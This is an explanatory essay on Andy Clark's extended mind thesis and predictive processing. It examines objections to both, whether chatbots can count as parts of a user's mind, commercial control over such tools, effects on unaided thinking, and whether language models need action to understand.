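# Andy Clark on predictive processing, the extended mind and generative AI

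## What do the extended mind and predictive processing claim?

Andy Clark (born 1957) is a British philosopher and cognitive scientist known for his work on the extended mind and predictive processing. The extended mind, which he developed with the philosopher David Chalmers, is the thesis that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be literal parts of a person's mind. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Other people built that theory, but Clark is one of its leading advocates, and in much of his recent work he tries to fit the two ideas together.

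Clark is Professor of Cognitive Philosophy at the University of Sussex. His university page, *Prof Andy Clark*, lists *Being There* (1997), which treats brain, body and world as one working whole, and *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), his book-length defence of the extended mind. He came to the predictive theory late. When introducing *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), which sets out the theory at length, he wrote that for many years he had thought the brain was probably a "rag-bag" of tricks that evolution had piled up, with no core principle behind them. *The Experience Machine*, which he discussed on the Mindscape Podcast in *Andy Clark on the Extended and Predictive Mind* (2023), is about how predictions shape the reality people experience.

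### Otto's notebook

The case for the extended mind has two steps, and the first is easier to accept. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start from the video game Tetris, in which a player must turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. The player can imagine the shape turned or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had timed both methods. They found that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. A merely pragmatic action, such as pouring cement into a hole in a dam, is done for the physical change itself.

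Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation in a different place, but that difference can't rule out its work as thinking, because whether place matters is the point in dispute. From this they draw what Clark later named the parity principle. If some part of the world does a job that we would accept without hesitation as part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", then it is part of the cognitive process.

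They call the general position active externalism. It holds that outside resources in active use can be part of the process of thinking. The word "active" distinguishes it from the older externalism of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, who argued that the meaning of a thought about water depends partly on what the local water is made of. Secretly swapping the water would not change how the thinker behaves, whereas taking away the Tetris button immediately makes the player worse at the game.

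A sceptic could accept all of this and still hold that beliefs stay in the head. The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes the argument about processing from the argument about beliefs, and calls the second more contentious. It is also the argument that made the paper famous. In the paper's example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry plays the same role for him as memory does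 for Inga. It is available when he needs it and, together with his wish to see the exhibition, explains where he goes.

They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin, but whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there. If beliefs explain such differences in behaviour, then the difference between the two men's beliefs is in their notebooks.

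The most common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later set of answers to critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and observes that one could describe Inga the same way: she believes that her memory holds the address, consults it, and learns where the museum is. Nobody describes her like that, because the extra step explains nothing and because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it. Clark says Otto uses his notebook just as unthinkingly.

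That answer is only as good as the habit it describes, which is why the argument needs conditions on the notebook. The 1998 paper picks out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

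Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last condition, since people can perhaps pick up beliefs subliminally, and Clark's later list leaves it out. The conditions don't have to be met perfectly. Otto showers without his notebook, but Inga sleeps and sometimes drinks too much, and she keeps her beliefs through both. The conditions still exclude a good deal. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of them, except for people who relied on computers and trusted them to an unusual degree. Clark later ruled out a book in his home library. He also ruled out Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe search results.

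Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis concerns processing and stored beliefs, and they allow that conscious experience may depend wholly on what happens inside the head. The thesis is stronger than the observation that people think better with tools. In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) distinguish the extended mind from what researchers call embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but does not include them. Most of the objections to Clark come from people who would accept the embedded view.

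### Two objections

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle interact closely with it, but they are not part of the muscle. Otto's constant use of his notebook and implicit trust in it show that it affects his thinking, but Adams and Aizawa say that to show it is part of his thinking, Clark would need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive.

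They offer two candidates, while admitting that psychology has no settled account. One is that cognition must involve non-derived content, meaning that a brain state, unlike ink on paper, does not get its meaning from convention. The other is that cognitive processes share a distinctive kind of causal mechanism. Human memory shows regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, that a notebook does not.

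Clark first answers that the joke misunderstands the claim, which is about the role a part plays in the whole thinker. Nobody supposes that the pencil thinks or that the notebook remembers anything by itself, and a single neuron does not think either. The blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes his complaint that it is "almost unintelligible" to ask whether one part of a thinker, such as a neuron or a pencil, is itself cognitive. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, another of his replies, Clark attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

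Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. The words in the pictures would have only conventional meaning, yet we would surely count the store as part of the Martians' memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that they never required every element of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, only that some of it does. This helps them less than they suppose. Otto and his notebook together have plenty of non-derived content, in Otto, even though the notebook has none, and the two sides disagree about whether the process to be judged is the notebook or the pair.

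The causal point is harder for Clark. He concedes that Otto's notebook works differently from Inga's memory, which reorganises itself while she is not using it and in which a clever experimenter could plant false recollections. But he claims that the information, once retrieved, guides reasoning and action in the same way. He adds that processes inside the head also differ from one another, since conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand may rely on very different computations. Adams and Aizawa reply that brains still process information differently from any gadget, and that this is why brains can manage language and recognise faces in varied conditions while computers and cell phones cannot. Computers now do both. The principle could still hold, because a machine might reach the same result by other means, but supporting it now requires evidence about those means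 rather than a list of things machines cannot do.

So the charge of fallacy is not quite right, because Clark and Chalmers argued from sameness of role rather than from coupling alone. Their argument does, however, depend on describing the role coarsely. Otto and Inga match only at the level of "stored information that guides action when needed", and in finer detail they differ in almost everything. Clark thinks we already recognise beliefs in animals at this coarse level and would do the same with Martians. Adams and Aizawa think a science of the mind should draw finer distinctions, and no experiment on Otto would settle the disagreement.

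A coarser description fits more things, though, which leads to the second objection, usually called cognitive bloat. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) reviews it. If a notebook is part of someone's mind, then the yellow pages might be too, as might any bit of the natural world that supplies information. Clark's defence is that a resource must meet his list of conditions. He wrote that a theory would have no value if it credited him with knowing every fact in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had paid the instalments and found room for it in the garage.

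The conditions do exclude the encyclopaedia. Smart tests them on a harder case, a version of Otto whose notes are stored in a database on the other side of the planet. Smart compares him to a person whose hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, is kept in a jar abroad and exchanges signals with the rest of the brain over the Internet. If the hippocampus still did its old job, we would probably still call it part of the person's mind, so distance alone cannot disqualify the database.

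These conditions put the boundary of the mind in a sensible place but don't quite explain why it should be there. Clark and Chalmers found them by considering what made Otto's case persuasive, and Clark himself calls them "rough-and-ready". The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Clark and Chalmers accept in the 1998 paper that in some intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether a belief is present. People also sometimes doubt their own memories, so not even everything in the head is automatically endorsed.

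### The predicting brain

Predictive processing starts from a different problem, which is how a brain works out what in the world is causing the noisy, ambiguous signals from the eyes and ears. According to the theory, the brain does this with a generative model, a learned model of how data (here, sensory signals) arise that can produce plausible new data of the same kind. The model has many levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. In *Embodied Prediction*, which builds on work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, Clark singles out the provocative consequence that what travels up from the senses is mostly prediction error. This is the difference between the input the system predicted and the input it received, so little travels up when the prediction is right.

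A prediction error may mean that the model is wrong, or only that the signal is unreliable. The brain therefore weights each error by its precision, the estimated reliability of the signal. In *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, Facchin compares this to how people act on criticism from someone they trust and ignore it from someone they don't.

A single step of the process fits in two lines:

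estimate = prior + K × error

K = sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)

Someone walks into a room expecting it to be 20 degrees and sees a thermometer that reads 26. The prior is 20 and the error is 6. Precision in this formula is one divided by the variance, so a prior precision of 0.25 means the expectation is typically off by about 2 degrees. If the thermometer is good, with a precision of 1, then K = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the new estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 6 = 24.8. If it is poor, with a precision of 0.0625 (typically off by 4 degrees), then K = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2, and the same reading moves the estimate only to 21.2. A brain that misjudged the thermometer's precision would therefore misjudge the room's temperature, even if it did the rest of the calculation correctly.

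According to the theory, this happens at many levels at once, and the brain must also estimate the precisions. Many of its advocates identify attention with this weighting. In their view, attending to something means increasing the precision assigned to the errors that come from it.

Active inference extends the theory to action. Besides revising its predictions, an agent can reduce prediction error by changing what it senses. The person in the warm room can open a window and let the room cool until the thermometer reads 20. Clark describes bodily movement in the same way, with the brain predicting the sensations of a raised arm and the arm moving until those sensations arrive.

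Some actions serve mainly to get better information, and the thermometer example shows why they are useful. Precisions add up in this simple case, so the variance that remains after a reading is one divided by their sum. The variance starts at 4. A reading from the poor thermometer would reduce it to 3.2, and a reading from the good one would reduce it to 0.8. An agent that had to choose one thermometer before looking at either would do better to choose the good one.

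### How Clark joins the two

The extended mind thesis had not explained what selects the right mix of inner and outer resources for a task, such as what makes Otto reach for his notebook, or a Tetris player for the button, at the right moment. Clark raised this "recruitment puzzle" against his own view in 2008. He could not easily answer that an inner manager surveys the options and picks one, because the manager would then look like the real mind and the notebook like its tool.

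In *Extending the predictive mind*, Clark (2024) answers with counterfactual prediction errors, the errors that would result from each action the agent could take. Kersten (2024), in *Recruitment Revisited*, gives the example of someone at a river who can test its depth with a stick or a foot. The brain compares the futures it would expect from each action and selects the one that promises the least error relative to its goals. For Otto, the error to avoid is failing to arrive at the museum, and looking up the address most reduces it. In an earlier passage that Facchin quotes, Clark calls consulting a phone and moving one's eyes to get a better view "expressions of the very same underlying strategy". No manager is needed for groupings of brain, body and notebook to form and dissolve as fluidly as groupings of brain areas do.

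Kersten thinks the account is promising but incomplete. People often bring tools into their thinking through slow, deliberate effort, as when a child learns to multiply on paper or a musician learns to read a score. Otto would have to copy his entries into a new notebook when the old one fell apart. Kersten therefore distinguishes the quick use of a tool that is ready to hand from the long work of making it ready, and holds that both can reduce error over time. Clark could accept this without giving up anything important.

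Facchin raises a deeper difficulty. Many defenders of the extended mind, including Clark, have held that a tool becomes part of the mind only when its user stops noticing it, as a blind person feels the pavement through a cane without noticing the cane. But if the brain selects the notebook because it expects precise information from it, and if high precision is attention, then Otto attends to his notebook, so it doesn't count as part of his mind. Facchin would drop the requirement that tools go unnoticed, because people can also be aware of the inner resources they use. That seems right, as when someone struggles to recall a name. But dropping the requirement weakens Clark's answer to the Otto 2-step, which relied partly on the notebook's going unnoticed.

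The combined theory does not help answer the bloat objection, and taken alone it would make the problem worse. A tourist who glances up at a street sign selects it by the same process that sends Otto to his notebook, but by Clark's own conditions the sign is not part of the tourist's mind. Being selected therefore can't be what makes something part of a mind. Kersten reads Clark as agreeing that the grounds for extension are still trust and availability. The new theory can at most explain how a resource comes to meet those conditions, as a brain that keeps track of reliability returns to a source that has worked well before.

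It works slightly better against Adams and Aizawa, who doubted that science would find interesting regularities that cover people together with their tools. A single rule for eye movements and phone look-ups is a candidate for such a regularity. But they could take it as a rule about how brains choose among tools, which would leave the tools outside the mind. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy starts from the same predictive theory as Clark and reaches the opposite conclusion. Burr and Jones describe the mind, on Hohwy's view, as "inferentially-secluded" behind a boundary, able to learn what lies beyond only from its sensory evidence. In *Busting out*, Clark rejects the inference from predictive brains to skull-bound minds and argues that such brains can be "apt participants in larger cognitive circuits".

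Predictive processing and the extended mind are compatible, but that does not make the notebook part of Otto's mind. Predictive processing gives a good explanation of why people reach for notebooks and phones, and a believer in embedded cognition could accept all of it. To argue that these things are sometimes parts of a mind, Clark still depends on the comparison with Inga.

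## In what sense does Clark think generative AI extends a human mind?

Clark applied his ideas to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), a short article in *Nature Communications*. Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other material. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and use tools. Clark argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", in which brains work fluidly with non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how we see AI's threats and promises.

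If people were already thinking with pens, diaries and maps, then AI is not an intrusion on a human mind that was self-sufficient before it. The notes to *Extending minds with generative AI*, an Artificial Thought podcast episode about the article, describe AI on this view as a new layer in a system that was already distributed. They also credit Clark with the term "extended cognitive hygiene" for the new skills people need when they reason with AI.

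Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, reports that Clark suggests trusting a chatbot less and treating it like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Clark also thinks people should do more of their own thinking before they turn to one. He does not regard extending one's mind as good or bad in itself.

None of this requires the extended mind, because a "hybrid thinking system" might just be a mind using a separate tool. Clark was more definite in an interview from about 2018, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes. He said that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in their brain, and he expected people to get used to this through "more personalized A.I." The conditions on Otto's notebook are the obvious test of whether a chatbot is properly integrated.

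### Otto with a chatbot

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with a chatbot that saves notes of what he tells it. When he asks a question, the software finds the relevant notes and adds them to the text from which the LLM produces its answer. (*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) discusses the separate question of whether an outside store could extend the LLM itself.) If Otto asks where the museum is, the answer comes from his own note, but if he asks which of its exhibitions he would like, the LLM produces an answer that nobody had written down.

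A chatbot on a phone can meet the first two conditions, constant use and easy access, for someone who consults it all day. Clark told Frankel that he worries about power cuts and cyberattacks that would make such services unavailable, but a short outage should matter no more than Inga's sleep does. A chatbot can also disappear for good because its user stops paying or its owner goes bankrupt, which makes it a fragile part of a mind, though brain tissue is fragile too.

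The automatic endorsement condition is harder to meet. Otto can reasonably accept the chatbot's report of his own note, although an LLM can garble a note in a way that paper can't. New content is riskier because it can be wrong even if everything he told the chatbot was right. Google searches failed this condition, and Clark's advice implies that chatbots should fail it too. A chatbot therefore passes Clark's test for an extended mind if its user is gullible, but not if the user carefully follows his advice.

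Some users do seem to come close to passing. Frankel describes how a team at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, such as scientists and managers. Those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (Umar, 2026) describes a study in which university students who used ChatGPT included more correct information in their written work, but were not significantly better at keeping out the false information it generated.

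In an earlier paper, *What 'Extended Me' knows*, Clark finds a related problem, a fundamental tension in attempts to explain an extended thinker's knowledge by the thinker's own cognitive skill. With a chatbot, much of that skill would be checking its answers, and a resource that a person has to keep checking looks more like a reference book than like memory.

Predictive processing suggests a way to ease the tension. A brain that tracks the precision of its sources could learn which kinds of question a chatbot answers dependably and which it answers poorly, and could then trust it without deliberation on the first kind. People who know they are good with faces and bad with names already treat their own memories this way. This would be hard to learn, though, because an LLM's false answers are often as fluent as its true ones, and a new version of the model may be reliable about different things.

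Clark later dropped the remaining condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past. Otto's saved notes meet this condition, but the new content does not. Chatbots make the condition harder to do without. Without it, someone who trusted a chatbot completely would already believe whatever it would tell them, on millions of questions they had never thought to ask. This is a worse case of cognitive bloat than the encyclopaedia in the garage.

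Clark could reply that there is no belief until the chatbot produces an answer. Noller (2025) points out in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* that an LLM recombines what it has learned and does not simply retrieve stored text. But Inga's memory also reorganises its contents, so this can't be the whole reply. A better one is that beliefs need some stability. A chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question, whereas Inga thinks the museum is on 53rd Street however one asks her.

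So the saved notes are reasonable candidates for Otto's beliefs, but the chatbot's other possible outputs are not. Beliefs were only half of the 1998 argument, though. The other half, which used the example of the Tetris player's button, set no conditions about trust. A writer who drafts a paragraph, asks a chatbot for objections and rewrites the paragraph is more like the Tetris player than like Otto, because the writer doesn't have to believe the objections. People don't endorse every idea that occurs to them either, and rejecting the bad ones is part of thinking.

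This is the most plausible sense in which AI extends a mind on Clark's view, and it fits his talk of thinking systems. His comparison with a colleague fits less well, since a colleague with a good idea normally has a mind of their own. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink note in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that the thesis allows other people to be parts of one's mind, but few sceptics will find that easier to accept than the claim that a notebook can be.

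### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that neither a notebook nor a colleague is a good model for generative AI. They imagine a speaker at a conference who wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but hard to read, and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and carries on. The opinion is the speaker's, though the colleague supplied part of it.

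They use the term "midtended cognition" for cases where a generative system does what the colleague did. By their definition, the system's contributions become part of the process by which a person intentionally creates something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo object that Otto's conditions suit passive objects. If only the user contributes anything purposeful, then a tool the user doesn't notice is doing what the user wants. This doesn't hold for a smart racket that adjusts its player's movements, because the player may feel completely at one with the racket while it makes some of the decisions. They compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. But they don't consider it a social partner, since they think AI systems lack real autonomy and understanding.

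Barandiaran had also connected the idea to predictive processing in earlier work with Almendros. If a brain acts by predicting the results of its own actions, then an autocomplete function shows the writer a prediction of what they were about to do, which they can adopt. Otto's notebook stores what he once thought but doesn't predict what he will think next.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo grade cases by "width" and "depth". Width is how much of the user's context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written. Depth is how finely the human and machine contributions interleave. They classify exchanges of finished products or whole paragraphs as conversation, and midtended cognition begins when the contributions interleave at about the scale of single words. Most chatbot use is therefore conversation. Giving an AI agent a programming task and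 getting back a finished program would also count as conversation, although the agent does far more of the work than autocomplete does. Midtended cognition covers something that Clark's conditions miss, but it excludes much of what people now do with AI.

The sense of authorship is also a weak test. In another of their examples, a diner hesitates over the wine list until AI glasses whisper the name of a wine that someone has paid to promote. The diner may feel as much like the author of that choice as the speaker did with "abstruse", even though the two cases differ in who selected the suggestion and why.

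### Who owns the other part

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo warn of an "intention economy", in which companies would sell influence over decisions that people are still forming. A company could tune an assistant to both its user's style and the company's own goals, and the user might be unable to tell.

If the extended mind thesis is true, this kind of control can include control over a person's beliefs. Someone who changed the address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street would have changed his belief about where the museum is without persuading him of anything. Something similar can happen to people with ordinary memories. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo, which Frankel describes, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

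In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) complains that Clark and Chalmers fail to consider the companies behind these tools, and asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's own mind. Stronge wants public or cooperative ownership of the technologies people think with, and AI systems that users can run and control themselves.

Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, distinguishes two interests that such arguments tend to conflate. Everyone has an interest in surroundings that support their thinking, whether or not those surroundings are part of their mind. Subscription software and cloud storage put this interest at risk, because users can lose access if they can't pay or the company fails. If the software is part of someone's mind, the authenticity of their mental life is also at risk. Much of the case for controlling these companies therefore holds even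 if Clark is wrong. His thesis would mainly make the wrongs more serious, as in Chalmers's remark (quoted by Stronge) that stealing a phone would be more like assault than theft.

It would also be hard to apply. Clowes and colleagues discuss a proposal that only Otto should have access to notes he keeps online. A company that wanted to comply would need to know which of its customers' data were parts of minds, and it would have to monitor the customers to find out. A chatbot adds another difficulty because the company's computers normally have to process Otto's notes to answer him. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* raises the possibility of requiring companies to make such data practically inaccessible to others, for instance by encryption. That would be easier with a system that ran on Otto's own device.

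The thesis could even help the companies avoid blame. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that discriminates between candidates. The blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the decisions are hers and so, apparently, is the blame. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues resist this conclusion in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, because an AI extension can also undermine its user's autonomy and so reduce responsibility. In any case, it seems doubtful that blame should depend so much on where Janet's mind ends, since she chose to rely on the system and the developer built it, whichever view is right.

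### The effect on unaided thinking

Otto's notebook helps him, but the conditions don't guarantee that an extension will be good for the person. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) asks what a technology does to human cognitive labour, rather than where the mind's boundary lies. Guest counts as AI any relationship in which a device appears to perform some of that labour, so even an abacus can qualify. Such a relationship can be beneficial (enhancement), neutral (replacement) or harmful (displacement).

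In the preprint of the paper, Guest (2025) links these labels to skill. People typically gain skills through enhancement, keep the ones they had under replacement, and lose them or fail to acquire them under displacement. A calculator doesn't harm an adult who can already add, but it displaces the arithmetic of a child who hasn't learnt to. That child might use the calculator constantly and trust it completely, so a device could meet Clark's conditions and still be harmful.

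Guest treats the typical use of chatbots as harmful because the user contributes only a prompt and loses the chance to learn anything substantial. This fairly describes a student who hands in whatever ChatGPT produces, but not a writer who asks it for objections to a draft. The category of displacement also groups together things that can occur separately. It includes hiding the human labour behind a machine, which a chatbot could do while making its users more skilful.

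Experiments give some support to Guest's worry about learning. In one that Frankel describes, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked 1,100 volunteers to research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and then write a short essay of advice. The ChatGPT users tended to write shorter essays with fewer references to facts. Melumad and Yun concluded that these users had learned more passively because ChatGPT had put the information together for them.

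Nataliya Kos'myna and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 volunteers as they wrote essays. One group used no tools, another could use Google, and a third could use ChatGPT. Brain connectivity was lowest in the ChatGPT group and highest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT users also found it harder to quote from their essays afterwards.

The volunteers who had worked without tools then wrote a second version of their essay with ChatGPT, and their connectivity stayed high. This fits Clark's advice to think first. He told Frankel that doing so makes "a huge difference" to the originality and structure of people's essays. But these volunteers already knew the subject from writing the first version, which may partly explain the result.

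People can also gain from AI, at least while they are using it. Umar describes work by Lee and Chung in which ideas that adults produced with ChatGPT were rated more creative than those produced with a web search or no technology. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the ChatGPT-assisted ideas were less varied as a group. Neither analysis followed people over time, so the gain may not last once they stop using ChatGPT.

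Otto's example could not have revealed the loss of variety because only Otto uses his notebook. Millions of people may think with the same LLM, and each might have better ideas while the group's ideas become more alike. Clark raised a related concern with Frankel. If people rely on AI for all their answers, he said, they will write less original work, and future LLMs, trained increasingly on LLM output, could get worse. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

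None of these experiments can show whether AI is ever part of a person's mind. If someone took Otto's notebook away, Clark, Adams and Aizawa would all expect him not to find the museum. Clark would say that Otto had lost part of his memory, while Adams and Aizawa would say that he had lost a tool he depended on. All three would also expect people to do better with a good tool. Brain recordings can't show which view is right either, because we would expect a less active brain both if some of the thinking had moved elsewhere and if the person had simply stopped thinking.

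The experiments are more useful for deciding which extensions we should want. Umar proposes measuring separately what students can do with AI, what they can do alone and what they can carry over to new tasks. He uses "developmental substitution" for cases in which AI does what a student was supposed to learn to do. How much unaided ability matters depends on the person. Otto's own memory is failing, so he would learn little he needs to know from a test of what he can do without his notebook. A student still has abilities to acquire, and will need some of them to judge when the chatbot is wrong.

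## What does Clark think language models lack?

A notebook can help Otto remember even though it understands nothing, and a chatbot might help people think in the same way. Whether LLMs understand anything is a separate question. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, an essay for TIME magazine, Clark (2024) approaches that question by comparing LLMs with brains.

Clark says that an LLM learns a generative model of text, much as a brain, according to predictive processing, learns a generative model of its sensory signals. But a brain predicts in order to choose actions, so it has to learn how its own actions will change what it senses. Clark, for example, has learned that if he steps on his cat's tail, he will probably see the cat squirm, hear it wail and perhaps feel its claws.

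Learning of this kind helps to separate causes from mere correlations. Clark often sees his cat and his furniture together because both are in his apartment. Suppose he sees the cat in half of his waking moments, and the furniture in exactly the same moments. Seeing the cat then raises the probability of seeing the furniture from 0.5 to 1, and someone who only watched might conclude that the cat makes the furniture appear. Clark can test this by carrying the cat to a park, where no furniture appears. If he treads on its tail there, he still gets scratched, which suggests that treading on the tail causes the scratch.

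Clark thinks that LLMs model more than text, because words describe how things look, taste and sound, and so give LLMs a real view of the world. But LLMs know action only through a "verbal fossil trail", such as a sentence about Andy treading on his cat's tail and another about what the cat did. He compares an LLM to someone who can read about every experiment ever done but can't carry one out. Being unable to act is a practical limitation, and Clark suspects it is also a deeper one. In his view, people truly understand a sentence about a cat scratching someone because they have learned, by acting, what causes what.

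The comparison favors LLMs more than Clark seems to intend. Reports of experiments describe interventions, so a careful reader could learn that treading on a cat's tail causes scratches without ever meeting a cat. Most people learned from reports that smoking causes cancer. The disadvantage of only reading is that you can't check a report that looks wrong or investigate something nobody has tried.

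In Clark's view, even an AI that could act would lack other things that people have. Human brains predict the state of the body, and thirst and hunger prompt people to drink and eat before they run dangerously short. People's survival depends on these predictions. People also share culture, science and art, through which they test their ideas together. Finally, they are "knowing knowers", who think of themselves as having knowledge and beliefs and can therefore set out to improve them. Clark saw nothing in the situation of AI systems in 2024 that would push them to develop these traits, but he thought none of these traits was "obviously off-limits" to future AI.

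### Is acting necessary for understanding?

Clark made a stronger claim in a 2024 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, written with Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek and Karl Friston. They call AI systems "passive" if they learn from recorded data and not by acting and sensing the results. Living things, they argue, constantly test their generative models by intervening in the world, which is "essential to the development of genuine understanding" and also gives them a sense that things matter. They suggest that future AI systems might learn what they can do in the world before passive training, or instead of it. MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024) reproduces the article's abstract and main points.

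There is good evidence that acting helps people understand. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, describes research on three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects well or make sense of other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants could recognise the same actions when an experimenter in a similar mitten performed them. But an LLM learns from far more language than any infant hears, and it may not need the same help.

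Di Paolo and colleagues take no position on whether LLMs are cognitive systems, and they expect that new designs could change the answer. Even if LLMs did understand, they argue, that understanding would rest on the embodied experience of the people whose words the models learned from. This claim is weaker than the one in the *Trends* article because it doesn't require the learner itself to have acted, only that somebody did. It also fits better with Clark's doubt in 2015 that a mind needs human-style embodiment.

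Experiments on small models show how much a passive learner can work out. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes one in which researchers trained a neural network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although they never showed it the rules or a board, the network kept an internal record of the position. When the researchers altered that record, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Other researchers trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when they introduced unusual detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets.

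Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Random Othello games cover all parts of the game, whereas taxi drivers keep to sensible routes. The researchers note that one Othello model passed tests of coherence after training on random games, but another failed them after training on championship games. So a passive learner can acquire a coherent model of at least a small world if the data cover it well. Acting is valuable because it lets a learner get the data it is missing. That is a good reason to build AI systems that act, but it doesn't show that understanding requires action.

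Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, concede that a learner with large and varied enough data might not need to act. They worry mainly that a system limited to human data may be unable to go beyond what humans already know. They also apply the idea of interactive learning to systems without bodies, such as a digital sports coach that learns which advice works from how athletes perform.

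In July 2026, Pezzulo returned to the subject with different colleagues in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026). They still describe AI training as mostly passive, with people selecting the data and action coming late. They point out that in humans, language builds on what a child has already learned by acting, while AI developers usually start with language and add the rest. But they say it is unclear which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Clark is not an author of either later paper, so he may not share this more cautious view.

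### Are an LLM's outputs actions?

The passive AI article first appeared online in 2023 and soon drew a reply. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that an LLM's outputs are already actions. People carry out plans that chatbots write, other software uses LLM output, and some of that output ends up on the web, where a later model may learn from it.

Kulveit and colleagues think LLMs mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects of their outputs. An animal acts and senses the results continuously, but developers trained a new generation of LLMs only about once a year, and little information about the old models' effects reached the new ones. They consider this a difference of degree and foresee three ways to reduce it. The slowest is for a new model to learn from web pages that contain the old one's output. Training a model further on its conversations with users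 would be faster, and updating it continuously as users respond would be fastest.

Calling an LLM's outputs actions shows little about it, since a printed train timetable also affects what people do. The fact that LLMs fit the theory of active inference also shows little, because the mathematics behind the theory can describe even swinging pendulums, as Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) observe in *The Problem of Meaning*. They reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose actions based on the future states they expect those actions to produce.

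Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about feedback, although its speed is not all that matters. Suppose a chatbot recommends a restaurant to a million people and the restaurant becomes crowded. The next model may be trained on reports of the crowds, but if nothing in the text identifies them as an effect of the last model's advice, it can learn only a correlation. Animals avoid this problem because the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, which helps it recognise the sensations it has caused. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds, who could find the one that shows them by waving a hand. This works only because the person knows when they waved.

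### Agents that run experiments

In January 2024 Clark wrote that AI systems had "no practical abilities to intervene on the world". That is now out of date, because developers connect LLMs to software that carries out the models' commands and returns the results. They call the combination an agent. An agent can run a program, read the error message and fix the program. The feedback can arrive within seconds, and the agent has a record of what it did.

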